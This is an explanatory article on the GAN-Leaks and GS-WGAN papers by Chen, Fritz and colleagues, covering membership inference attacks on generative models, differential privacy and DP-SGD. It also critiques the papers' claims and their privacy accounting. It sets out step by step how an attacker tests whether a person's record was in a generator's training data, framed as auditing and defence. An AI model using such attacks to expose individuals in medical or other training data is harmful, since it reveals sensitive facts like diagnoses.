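# Mario Fritz and co-authors on the privacy of generative models: GAN-Leaks and GS-WGAN

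## Membership inference and differential privacy in generative models

A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones that resemble them, such as faces, sentences or patient records. Such models are useful to hospitals, disease registries and banks because privacy law restricts what data they may share. Deleting names from the records does not prevent people from being identified. The slides for computer scientist Dingfan Chen's talk *Privacy-preserving Generative Modeling* cite an estimate that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together are enough to identify 87% of the US population. A hospital could instead train a generative model on its records and publish synthetic patients, or share the generator itself. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, is working on something similar for cancer patients. Its *Generating synthetic data to preserve patient privacy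 in cancer registry* describes synthetic datasets for users outside the agency.

Everything the generator can produce derives from real people, so its output may reveal who they were. In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured this leakage by testing whether a given record was in the training set. In *GS-WGAN*, Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) limited it by training a generator with a mathematical privacy guarantee. CISPA's *PriSyn Abschlussbericht* (2026), the final report of a later project on synthetic health data, still warns that weak evaluation methods make the risks of sharing such data easy to underestimate.

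Chen is the first author of both papers and Mario Fritz the last. According to the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Fritz joined its faculty in 2018, after leading a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, and also coordinates the EU-funded network ELSA (European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI). Fritz supervised and reviewed Chen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Privacy-preserving Machine Learning*. In it, Chen (2023) gives GS-WGAN a chapter and reports having proposed its idea, implemented it and run all its experiments. The thesis mentions GAN-Leaks only in a list of further work, since its chapter on attacking generative models deals with the newer diffusion models. Chen now leads a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen.

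The Helmholtz Association, a German research organisation, partly funded both papers through the same two projects. Trustworthy Federated Data Analytics was about analysing data that stay with the institutions holding them. PRO-GENE-GEN, short for "Protecting Genetic Data with Synthetic Cohorts from Deep Generative Models", had about 360,000 euros for three years. Fritz's group page, CISPA's *Mario Fritz*, lists him as coordinator of both projects. PRO-GENE-GEN had a second coordinator, the bioinformatician Matthias Becker of the German Center for Neurodegenerative Diseases. According to CISPA's *Virtual cohorts for medical research*, the researchers planned to use the genetic data of, for example, a thousand people to produce about as many synthetic records, which other scientists could analyse with their usual tools.

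### How a GAN learns from its training data

Both papers concentrate on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the latent code, into a sample G(z). The discriminator D looks at a sample and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how real it looks. Training pulls the two in opposite directions on one objective:

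min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real record and E stands for an average. Each discriminator update raises the scores of real records and lowers those of generated ones. Each generator update changes the generator's parameters so that its samples score higher. Over many rounds, the samples come to look like the training data.

The real records x occur only in the first term, which does not involve the generator, so no generator update uses a real record directly. The generator instead receives a gradient that indicates how each generated sample would have to change for the discriminator to score it higher. This gradient can still leak private information, because the discriminator's parameters depend on the real records. If the discriminator has memorised a particular face, its gradients can steer the generator towards that face. Developers normally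 discard the discriminator after training and release only the generator, but the generator may already contain information about the real records.

A variational autoencoder, the other common design in 2020, has an encoder that compresses each real record into a latent code and a decoder that rebuilds the record from the code. Training makes the rebuilt records more accurate and keeps the codes close to a simple known distribution, so the decoder can later turn random codes into new samples.

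### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tests whether a given record was in a model's training set. The attacker has the record and some access to the trained model, perhaps only to its outputs (black-box access), perhaps also to its parameters (white-box access). In GAN-Leaks, Chen and colleagues define the ideal attacker as one who computes the probability of membership, given the record and the model, and answers yes when it is at least one half. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a GAN, so a practical attack computes a score that should rise with it and answers yes when the score is above a threshold.

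Such a score is informative only if the model treats members differently from non-members, which happens mainly because of overfitting. Suppose a large generator is trained on 200 faces. The network can store all of them, and copies easily pass the discriminator, so a member's face has a near copy among the outputs, unlike a stranger's. With 200,000 faces, the same network has to rely much more on what faces have in common, and a stranger's face will typically be about as close to the outputs as a member's.

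Membership inference can reveal sensitive information even to an attacker who already holds the record, because the people in a dataset usually have something in common. If a clinic trains a generator only on its dementia patients, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis, even if the record itself contains only a genome or a few laboratory values. Leaks of genetic data are more serious because people cannot change their genomes and share much of them with relatives. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025) applies membership inference to generators of genetic data.

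### Average scores and exposed individuals

Membership inference attacks are usually evaluated by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect attack yields 1. In GAN-Leaks, Chen and colleagues report the AUC of their attacks.

AUC averages an attack's performance over everyone, so it can hide serious privacy harm to a few people. For example, if a generator is trained on 10,000 patients, it might memorise the records of 100 because they are so unusual. If an attack scores those 100 above every non-member and does no better than chance on the remaining 9,900, its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. That is barely better than random guessing, even though the attack has identified 100 people with certainty.

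A better measure for such cases is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. It sets the threshold so that very few non-members are wrongly flagged, say one in a thousand, and then counts the share of members the attack finds. In the example, the attack finds all 100 exposed patients plus about ten others by luck. That is 1.1% of the members, eleven times the 0.1% that guessing would find.

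The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. An attack that correctly rules out 40% of non-members but cannot tell the remaining 60% from members has a respectable AUC of 0.7. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, it finds only 1.7% of members, so a positive result is hardly evidence that a particular record was in the training data.

The false-positive rate has to be low because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might check. If 1,000 of a million candidates are members, a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags almost 10,000 non-members, about ten for every member.

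### Differential privacy

An attack that fails proves little, since the next one may be cleverer. Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and others developed in the 2000s, approaches the question from the other side and limits what any attack could achieve. Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz (2023), in *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling*, state the definition as follows. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

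Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for every set of possible outputs O and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. For a generative model, M is the whole training algorithm and its output is the trained model. The definition requires that no outcome of training become much more likely because one person's record was present. The factor e^ε says how much more likely, and δ is a small extra allowance, often 0.00001, for cases that break the ratio. Smaller values of both protect more.

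The inequality must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, even when that record is an extreme outlier, so the hundred unusual patients above get the same guarantee as everyone else. Some papers take "differ in one record" to mean adding or removing a record, while others take it to mean replacing one record with another, so their ε values may not be directly comparable. A replacement is a removal and an addition, so a simple conversion from the first definition to the second doubles ε.

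To achieve such a guarantee, one has to know how much a single record can matter. The sensitivity of a computation f is the largest change that one record can cause in its result:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₂

taken over all pairs of datasets that differ in one record. If f counts the diabetics in a hospital, adding or removing a patient changes the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. The Gaussian mechanism then adds random noise from a normal distribution to the result, with a standard deviation σ in proportion to Δ. It suffices that

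σ ≥ Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The standard proof of this formula covers ε below 1. For the diabetes count, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7. Noise of that size would barely change a hospital's count of 3,000 diabetics, but it would make a count of 12 close to useless.

Training a neural network is a far more complicated computation than a count, and nobody knows a useful bound on how much one record can change the final parameters. DP-SGD, which Martin Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoids the question by controlling every training step. Ordinary training computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters, from a small batch of records. DP-SGD makes the following changes:

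1. It computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing g by g / max(1, ‖g‖₂/C). One record can now add at most C to the sum, so adding or removing a record gives a sensitivity of C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and applies the Gaussian mechanism, with noise in proportion to C.
4. It updates the parameters with the noisy result.

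Each training step leaks a little information about the data, and the leaks add up over thousands of steps. The total ε depends on the amount of noise, the fraction of the data in each batch and the number of steps. Clipping distorts the gradients and noise makes them less precise, so the model loses accuracy. Chen points out that the noise needed for a given ε grows as the dataset shrinks, which is a problem for medicine, where datasets are often small and each record has thousands of entries.

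The method is suitable for data sharing because of the post-processing rule. If M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, so does anything computed from its output without further access to the original data. A hospital that has trained a generator this way can publish a million synthetic patient records for anyone to analyse without increasing ε. The rule also covers attacks not yet invented, since an attack is a computation on the output.

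Differential privacy protects only what has passed through the private procedure. Chen and colleagues caution in their survey that developers easily overlook the mean and standard deviation they used to rescale the data. If those are published without added noise, the stated ε no longer describes the release. Conversely, a component that is never released needs no protection of its own, and GS-WGAN relies on this.

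### What ε permits an attack

The two ideas meet in one line of algebra. Fix a record and an attack, and let O be the set of trained models for which the attack answers "member". Let D contain the record and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ O] is the attack's true-positive rate for that record, Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] is its false-positive rate, and the definition becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

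With a negligible δ, this gives the following ceilings on the share of members that any attack can find.

| ε | Ceiling at a 1% false-positive rate | Ceiling at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 1 the guarantee is useful because an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most 2.7% of members. At ε = 10 the guarantee is very weak. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the right-hand side of the inequality at the same 1% false-positive rate is 220, or 22,000%, and a bound above 100% excludes nothing. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" adds only that the attack must miss about one member in 22,000. The bound on identified members is informative again only at very low false-positive rates. For example, an attack that wrongly flags one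 non-member in a million can identify at most 2.2% of members.

Chen and colleagues use ε = 10 for the main comparisons in GS-WGAN, following earlier work, and Chen's thesis treats values below 10 as acceptable in practice. Fritz told CISPA that synthetic data from differentially private models comes with guarantees of "no privacy risks for patients". Differential privacy guarantees only a bound on the risk, and how much protection that bound gives depends on ε.

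The proof allows for an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. Real attackers know much less, so a large ε does not mean that an attack will succeed. Chen therefore treats attacks as a way to audit a model, since they give a lower bound on its privacy loss and differential privacy gives an upper bound. If an attack finds 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, rearranging the inequality shows that the training procedure's ε is at least ln(20), or about 3. If the same procedure comes with a proof of ε = 10, its true ε lies between 3 and 10, and only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow the gap.

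## GAN-Leaks: testing whether a record was in the training data

Chen and colleagues presented GAN-Leaks at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in November 2020. Two groups had already attacked generative models. *LOGAN*, by Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017), describes an attack that uses a GAN's own discriminator. The attacker scores every candidate record with the discriminator and names the n highest-scoring records as members, where n is the size of the training set. Against a GAN trained on a random tenth of a face dataset, this found all the members, compared with 10% for random guessing. An attacker who has only the GAN's outputs can train a second GAN on them and use the second GAN's discriminator, but this found only 40% of the members.

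In *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks Against Generative Models*, Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019) describe two attacks that don't use a discriminator. The Monte Carlo attack draws many samples from the model, typically a million, and counts how many fall within a small radius of the record. It was right about 60% of the time against a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did worse against GANs. The second attack was much stronger but worked only on variational autoencoders.

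LOGAN's strong attack needs the discriminator, which attackers seldom have. Researchers commonly publish the generator with its parameters, but nobody had tried to exploit them to attack a GAN. The Monte Carlo experiments used only small images.

### Four kinds of access

Chen and colleagues sort attacks by which parts of the GAN the attacker can reach.

| Setting | What the attacker has | Where it could arise |
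|---|---|---|
| Full black-box | Generated samples only | A hospital publishes synthetic records |
| Partial black-box | Samples, and control of the latent code behind each | An image-editing service lets users adjust a face |
| White-box | The generator's parameters | Researchers publish a trained generator |
| Accessible discriminator | The generator and the discriminator | Developers publish the whole GAN for further training |

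They built attacks for the first three settings and used LOGAN for the last.

### The attack

All three attacks have the same steps:

1. Find the closest thing to the record that the generator can produce.
2. Measure the distance between the two.
3. Call the record a member if the distance is below a threshold.

The reasoning starts from the ideal attacker, who knows the probability that the record was in the training set. Chen and colleagues assume that this probability is proportional to the probability that the generator would produce the record, since a generator learns to imitate its training data. A GAN has no formula for the second probability either, so they estimate it from k generated samples:

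P(x) ≈ (1/k) · Σ exp(−L(x, G(zᵢ)))

L is the distance between the record x and a sample. Each term shrinks exponentially as L grows, so the nearest sample contributes most of the sum. The attack uses only that sample, and adding the others made almost no difference.

Using the nearest sample matters. Hayes and colleagues had also tried a simple attack that averaged each record's distance to many generated samples, and it did no better than guessing. If a generator has memorised a face, a few of its outputs are close copies and thousands are unrelated faces, so the copies barely change the average.

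For faces, L has three parts. The first is the squared difference between pixels. The second, LPIPS, compares the features that a trained image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures, which captures realistic detail that pixel differences miss. The third penalises latent codes of implausible length, because the search could otherwise reach codes that the generator never received in training. For patient records and location data, L is just the squared difference.

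How the attacker finds the closest reproduction depends on access:

- **With outputs only**, the attacker collects 20,000 samples and takes the nearest.
- **With control of the latent code**, the attacker searches for the code whose output is nearest. Powell's method does this by trying changes along one direction after another, so it needs only the resulting distances.
- **With the generator's parameters**, the attacker can calculate how each change to the code would alter the distance. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, uses these gradients and an estimate of their curvature. It finds closer matches than Powell's method in most cases and needs far less computation.

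A search that got stuck before finding the closest match would make a training record look like one from outside the training data. To check for this, Chen and colleagues ran the white-box search on images the generators had produced, for which an exact match must exist. The search succeeded more than 99% of the time for each of four GANs.

### Correcting for difficult records

Some records are hard for any generator to reproduce, whether or not they were in its training data. The attack therefore subtracts the error under a reference model, a generator trained on similar data that does not include the record:

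L_cal = L(x, victim's closest output) − L(x, reference's closest output)

In an invented example, one photograph shows a plain face against a white wall and was not in the training data. A second photograph, which was in the training data, shows a face with sunglasses and a busy street behind it.

| | Error under victim | Error under reference | Calibrated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain face, non-member | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
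| Cluttered face, member | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.35 on the victim model's error alone, the attack misclassifies both faces. It labels the plain face a member because any face generator can approximate it, and it labels the cluttered face a non-member. After calibration, a threshold of zero classifies both correctly, because the victim model reproduces the cluttered face much better than a model that was not trained on it, but has no such advantage on the plain face.

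Chen and colleagues support the subtraction with a theorem. The probability of membership, they show, is approximately σ(−L_cal), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so the best possible attack just puts a threshold on the calibrated error. The proof compares how likely training was to produce this particular victim with the record and without it. Under the proof's assumptions, the ratio of the two is

exp(−L(x, victim)) / average of exp(−L(x, other model))

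where the average runs over the models that training without the record might have produced. If one reference model can stand in for that average, the logarithm of the ratio is −L_cal.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Half the candidates must be members, or the threshold shifts. The records must be independent. Training must favour models in proportion to exp(−total reconstruction error), with no other preference among parameters. This partly describes how a variational autoencoder is trained, but a GAN's generator is trained to fool a discriminator and never minimises reconstruction error directly. The models that training without the record could produce must also be so alike that one can represent them all. In the black-box experiments on faces, the reference was a GAN trained on a different face collection, which differs noticeably from the model in the proof. The theorem justifies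 trying the subtraction, but it does not establish that the attack is near-optimal against real GANs.

### What the experiments found

The experiments used three datasets: celebrity faces from CelebA, the records of 41,307 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, and the Instagram check-ins of 34,336 users in New York. Chen and colleagues attacked five types of GAN and a plain variational autoencoder. Of the GANs, PGGAN, WGANGP and DCGAN are general designs, MEDGAN is for patient records, and VAEGAN combines a GAN with a variational autoencoder.

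The size of the training set mattered enormously. These are the AUCs of the output-only attack before calibration, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Training records | Faces, PGGAN | Patients, WGANGP | Patients, MEDGAN | Check-ins, WGANGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
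| Largest set tested | 0.51 (20,000) | 0.52 (8,192) | 0.51 (8,192) | 0.50 (10,000) |

The attack is almost perfect against a training set of 512 faces but nearly useless against one of 20,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that a training set of fewer than 10,000 records is "highly likely" to compromise membership privacy. This conclusion is too broad for MEDGAN, where the output-only attack is close to guessing with about 1,000 or more patients, and even the calibrated white-box attack reaches only 0.65 there. The warning still matters for medical datasets with only a few hundred patients.

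More access to the model helps the attacker, sometimes a great deal. The next table gives the AUCs of attacks on models trained on 20,000 faces. The GAN-Leaks results include calibration.

| Access and attack | PGGAN | WGANGP | DCGAN | VAEGAN | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, Monte Carlo | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Outputs, LOGAN | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
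| Outputs, GAN-Leaks | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Latent code, GAN-Leaks | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Parameters, GAN-Leaks | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Whole model, earlier attacks | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the four GAN figures come from LOGAN's discriminator attack, and the autoencoder figure comes from the reconstruction attack of Hilprecht and colleagues. Access to PGGAN's discriminator raises the attack's AUC from 0.68 to 0.91, which is a strong reason not to publish the discriminator.

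The variational autoencoder is the most exposed model, since it is trained to reconstruct its training records accurately, which is what GAN-Leaks measures. VAEGAN has a similar training objective, but a weak test can miss its leakage. An auditor who looked only at its outputs would get an AUC of 0.51 and might call it safe, while an attacker with the parameters gets 0.76.

CelebA has several photographs of many people, so the training set can be chosen by photograph or by person. If photographs are picked at random, a non-member photograph may show someone whose other photographs the generator was trained on. Picking people and including all their photographs makes members and non-members easier to tell apart. For PGGAN, the white-box attack without calibration has an AUC of 0.54 on the random split and 0.59 on the split by person. The calibrated figures evidently belong to the split by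 person, because the uncalibrated values reported beside them match the earlier results for that split. This split is fairly realistic, since people usually want to hide that they are in a dataset at all. But it tests whether a person was in the data, so the calibrated AUC of 0.68 should not be read as the chance of recognising one particular photograph.

GAN-Leaks makes some claims that are stronger than its tables support. According to the abstract, calibration "consistently boosts the attack performance in all cases", but it lowers the white-box AUC from 0.99 to 0.96 against MEDGAN with 64 patients and leaves it at 0.55 against DCGAN on faces. The text puts the gain for VAEGAN at 0.2, but the table shows a gain of 0.13, from 0.63 to 0.76. GAN-Leaks also claims that its output-only attack beats LOGAN's on patient and location data, but LOGAN's does better against WGANGP with 1,024 patients,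 at 0.92 to 0.89.

Calibration still matters. With 4,096 Instagram users, it raises the output-only attack's AUC from 0.50, equivalent to guessing, to 0.65, revealing a leak that the uncalibrated attack missed. Chen and colleagues do not report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so we cannot tell from the tables who is at risk.

### DP-SGD as a defence

Chen and colleagues then trained PGGAN on faces with DP-SGD, a training method that protects privacy by clipping each record's gradient and adding noise. They left out the other models because the noise ruined the samples those models produced. Even with PGGAN, they had to limit the noise to the highest level that still gave good pictures, and training took ten times as long.

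The defence weakened all three attacks. The AUC fell from 0.54 to 0.53 with outputs only, from 0.58 to 0.56 with the latent code, and from 0.68 to 0.59 with the parameters. The defence did very little for small training sets. With 512 faces, the white-box attack still reached an AUC of 0.98.

With so little noise, ε was above 10^10, which is too large for the formal guarantee to be useful. Clipping and slight noise may have made PGGAN memorise less, which would explain the lower AUC, but resistance to this attack does not ensure protection against others, as a small ε would.

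Hayes and colleagues had found the same trade-off between privacy and image quality. Their discriminator attack did no better than guessing against a differentially private GAN with ε = 1.5 and reached 85% accuracy at ε = 28.3, but the generated images were very bad whenever ε was below 10.

### Does a distant nearest sample mean privacy?

The output-only attack closely resembles a test that data publishers use routinely, usually under the name "distance to closest record". The test takes little compute, whereas stronger attacks often train many extra "shadow" models, which *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes as impractical for a company that releases new synthetic data every week. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) uses a closest-distance attack to assess synthetic behavioural-health data intended for public release.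 *CoRTeC* (2026) still includes the test among its four attacks, with the caveat that attacks "bound leakage only as far as they are strong".

There is now good evidence that the nearest-sample test is weak. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, audited six implementations of differentially private generators for tables of data. In 24 experiments, a stronger output-only attack detected 16 cases in which a generator leaked more than its stated ε allowed, while the nearest-sample test detected 7. In the 9 cases the nearest-sample test missed, its AUC was close to 0.5, compared with at least 0.95 for the stronger attack.

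In the stronger attack, the attacker trains thousands of generators with and without the target record and learns how the record changes the answers to queries about the synthetic data. If a patient has a very rare occupation, the generator may copy it into synthetic records that are otherwise quite different from the patient's. The nearest synthetic record is then no closer to the patient's than it would have been without the patient in the training data, but the presence of the occupation reveals that the patient was included.

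Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, found a similar failure in a test for whole datasets, which synthetic data passes if it is no closer to the training records than other real records are. In seven of nine combinations of generator and dataset, every synthetic dataset passed, although membership attacks on some unusual records had AUCs above 0.8. The criticism does not apply directly to Chen and colleagues' attack, which scores one record at a time. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synth-MIA*, compared attacks across 48 datasets and nine kinds of generator and found that no attack was always best. They recommend running many attacks and reporting the worst result.

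Even a better attack that uses only a generator's output can miss almost all of the leakage. Annamalai and colleagues audited several generators, including an implementation of MST with ε = 4, which works from noisy statistical tables and is not a GAN. Their stronger output-only attack gave a lower bound of 0.00 on its true ε. An attack on the model's parameters gave a lower bound of 3.10 on a tiny dataset chosen to maximize the leak.

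In GAN-Leaks, Chen and colleagues call their output-only attack "low-skill" and propose using the white-box version to check differentially private generators. Annamalai and colleagues overlooked that version and described LOGAN as the only white-box attack on synthetic-data generators. They used LOGAN on the discriminator of the GAN they audited and wrote that they did not know how to attack the generator effectively, though GAN-Leaks offers a way to do that.

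The white-box search finds a closer match than 20,000 random samples would, but it could also miss the patient with the rare occupation, because it still tests whether the generator can reproduce the whole record. For the audited GAN, access to the trained discriminator did not bring the estimate near the stated ε. At ε = 4, only an attacker who could tamper with the gradients during training came close, with an estimate of about 3.

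## GS-WGAN: training a generator with a privacy guarantee

GAN-Leaks tested DP-SGD as a defence and found that the images stayed usable only with so little noise that ε exceeded 10^10. Chen and colleagues designed GS-WGAN ("gradient-sanitized Wasserstein GAN") to produce usable images with a much smaller ε, and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2020. They reasoned that because developers don't publish the discriminator, it can train on the real records without noise, and only the information that passes from it to the generator needs protection.

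Most earlier private GANs applied DP-SGD to the discriminator. The generator learns only from the discriminator, so by the post-processing rule it has the same privacy guarantee. But the added noise and the clipping both weaken the discriminator, which makes it a worse guide for the generator. With a standard GAN loss, Chen and colleagues measured gradient lengths of 12 ± 10, while a typical clipping bound is about 4. The best bound also depends on the architecture and the learning rate, so developers have to search for it again when either changes.

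### Adding noise between the discriminator and the generator

By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient that updates the generator is a product of two factors:

generator's gradient = (change in loss per change in the image) × (change in the image per change in the parameters)

The discriminator supplies the left factor, called the upstream gradient. For a 28 × 28 picture of a digit, it has 784 numbers, one per pixel, which show how to change the picture to raise the discriminator's score. The right factor depends only on the generator and the latent code, so computing it requires no real data.

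GS-WGAN therefore clips the upstream gradient u to a maximum length C, adds Gaussian noise, and only then multiplies by the right factor J:

private gradient = [clip(u, C) + N(0, σ²C²)] × J

The multiplication is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. With C = 1 and σ = 1.07, as in the main experiments, the noise across 784 pixels has a typical length of about 30, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 1, so a single noisy gradient is nearly all noise. The generator can learn only because the errors partly cancel over many images and thousands of updates.

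### A loss that fixes the clipping bound

Chen and colleagues use the Wasserstein loss to choose C without a search. With this loss, the discriminator gives each image an unbounded score instead of a probability, and it learns to maximize the gap by which the average score of real images exceeds that of generated ones. Its score may change by at most 1 per unit of distance between images. Under this constraint, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated data would have to be moved to match the real data.

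A gradient penalty enforces the constraint approximately. The discriminator minimises

−E[D(x)] + E[D(x̃)] + w · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖₂ − 1)²]

where x is a real image, x̃ a generated one, x̂ a random blend of the two, and w the weight of the penalty. The last term grows whenever the gradient's length departs from 1. In theory the best discriminator has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so C = 1 is a natural choice. In the training run that Chen and colleagues plot, average lengths stay between about 1.1 and 1.6, and clipping removes comparatively little.

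The penalty encourages short gradients but doesn't guarantee them, so the privacy proof relies on the clipping. If training goes badly and the gradients grow, the images get worse, but clipping still bounds each gradient.

### A thousand discriminators

GS-WGAN also splits the training data into disjoint subsets and trains a separate discriminator on each. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, 60,000 training images go to 1,000 discriminators, 60 images each. Training then runs as follows:

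1. Each discriminator trains for 2,000 steps with a temporary generator of its own. This warm start adds no noise, because neither network will be published.
2. A new generator, the one for release, starts from scratch.
3. At every step, the algorithm picks one discriminator at random and updates it on its own 60 images and on new generated ones.
4. That discriminator returns upstream gradients for a batch of generated images. The algorithm clips them, adds noise and updates the generator.
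5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat 20,000 times, so each discriminator guides the generator about 20 times.

A discriminator trained on only 60 images can easily memorise them, but each image can influence only one of the thousand discriminators. Chen and colleagues tried between 250 and 1,500 subsets and found that 1,000 gave a good balance. Using more did not reliably improve the generated images.

### The privacy cost of one update

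To add up the privacy cost of thousands of noisy steps, GS-WGAN uses Rényi differential privacy, which the computer scientist Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017. A randomised procedure M satisfies (λ, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy, for an order λ above 1, if

(1/(λ − 1)) · log E[(Pr[M(D) = x] / Pr[M(D′) = x])^λ] ≤ ρ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, where the average is over outputs x of M(D′). Instead of limiting the ratio of the two probabilities for every outcome, the Rényi version limits an average of the ratio raised to the power λ. A larger λ gives more weight to the most revealing outcomes.

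Its advantage is simple bookkeeping. At a fixed λ, the costs ρ of successive steps just add up. At the end, a total of ρ converts into ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1)

and one can choose the λ that gives the smallest ε.

The privacy loss from a generator update depends on the sensitivity of the upstream gradient, which has a length of at most 1 after clipping. Changing one record changes the discriminator, which in the worst case reverses a gradient of length 1. The old and new gradients are then 2 apart, so Δ = 2. In DP-SGD, removing a record gives a sensitivity of only the clipping bound C, which is 1 here. But in GS-WGAN the gradient for a generated image exists with or without the record, so the sensitivity is 2 whether neighbouring datasets differ by a removal or a replacement.

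Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a Rényi cost of λΔ²/(2σ²), which is 2λ/σ² for Δ = 2. An update uses a batch of B generated images, and the same discriminator scores them all. If it has learned something from the record, any of the B gradients may reveal it, so their costs add up:

ρ = B · 2λ/σ² = 2Bλ/σ²

This is the paper's theorem that each update satisfies (λ, 2Bλ/σ²)-Rényi differential privacy.

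### From one update to ε = 10

The reported ε of 10 depends almost entirely on subsampling, the random choice of a discriminator for each update. Chen and colleagues don't give their batch size, but a later benchmark ran their released code with B = 32. With that batch size, λ = 2 and σ = 1.07, each update would add about 112 to the privacy loss without subsampling, and 20,000 updates would add over two million. With subsampling, a record's discriminator has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of guiding any given update, and an attacker does not know which updates it guided. Chen and colleagues use a theorem by Yu-Xiang Wang, Borja Balle and Shiva Kasiviswanathan to calculate how much this uncertainty reduces the privacy loss.

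However, subsampling helps much more when the privacy loss is small to begin with. GS-WGAN draws one discriminator for the whole batch, so a given record can affect all 32 gradients or none of them. Applying the theorem to the whole update lowers the privacy loss at λ = 2 only from 112 to about 99. Applying it separately to each of the 640,000 noisy gradients, as if each came from its own random draw, gives a much smaller total ε of about 54, or about 10 if σ is also measured in units of the sensitivity, which doubles the noise. But the published algorithm makes one draw per update, so the theorem for a single update does not give ε = 10 for the whole run.

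In their later survey of private generative models, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that privacy loss accumulates much faster in this design than in DP-SGD, because each generated image in a batch counts as one noisy release, "possibly without the advantage of subsampling". DP-SGD on a discriminator needs only one noisy release per update.

These problems make the reported ε weaker evidence of privacy than it appears, and an ε of 10 is a weak guarantee even if it is correct. They don't show that the published generators leak badly, because the calculation allows for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, whereas a real attacker sees only the finished generator.

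The guarantee also does not cover the discriminators, as the survey points out. GAN-Leaks found that access to the discriminator usually gave the strongest attack, and each discriminator in GS-WGAN trains on just 60 images. A hospital that used GS-WGAN would have to keep all 1,000 discriminators secret or delete them.

### Image quality at the reported ε of 10

Chen and colleagues compared GS-WGAN with four other private generators at ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. One measure was the Inception Score, which is high when a trained classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover all the classes. With ten classes, it cannot exceed 10. On MNIST, GS-WGAN scored 9.23, close to the 9.80 of real digits, while the best of the other four scored 4.76. On Fashion-MNIST the lead was smaller, 5.32 to 3.68.

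A more practical test is to train a classifier on 60,000 synthetic images and see how well it recognises real ones. These are the accuracies on MNIST:

| Classifier | GS-WGAN | Best private baseline | Non-private GAN | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
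| XGBoost | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Average of 13 classifiers | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The accuracy of the convolutional network (CNN), a standard design for recognising images, falls by 0.15 when images from a non-private GAN replace real ones. Making the GAN private lowers accuracy by another 0.04, a surprisingly small drop.

A private baseline beats GS-WGAN on five of the 13 classifiers, all five of which use decision trees, although the abstract says that GS-WGAN "consistently outperforms" earlier methods. DP-Merf, which adds noise once to a statistical summary of the dataset and then fits a generator to that summary, wins on random forest and XGBoost. The non-private GAN does even worse than GS-WGAN on these two classifiers, so GS-WGAN's noise is probably not why it loses. GAN images seem to suit neural networks better than decision trees. Averaged over all 13 classifiers,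 GS-WGAN's lead over DP-Merf is only 0.03, far less than the Inception Scores suggest.

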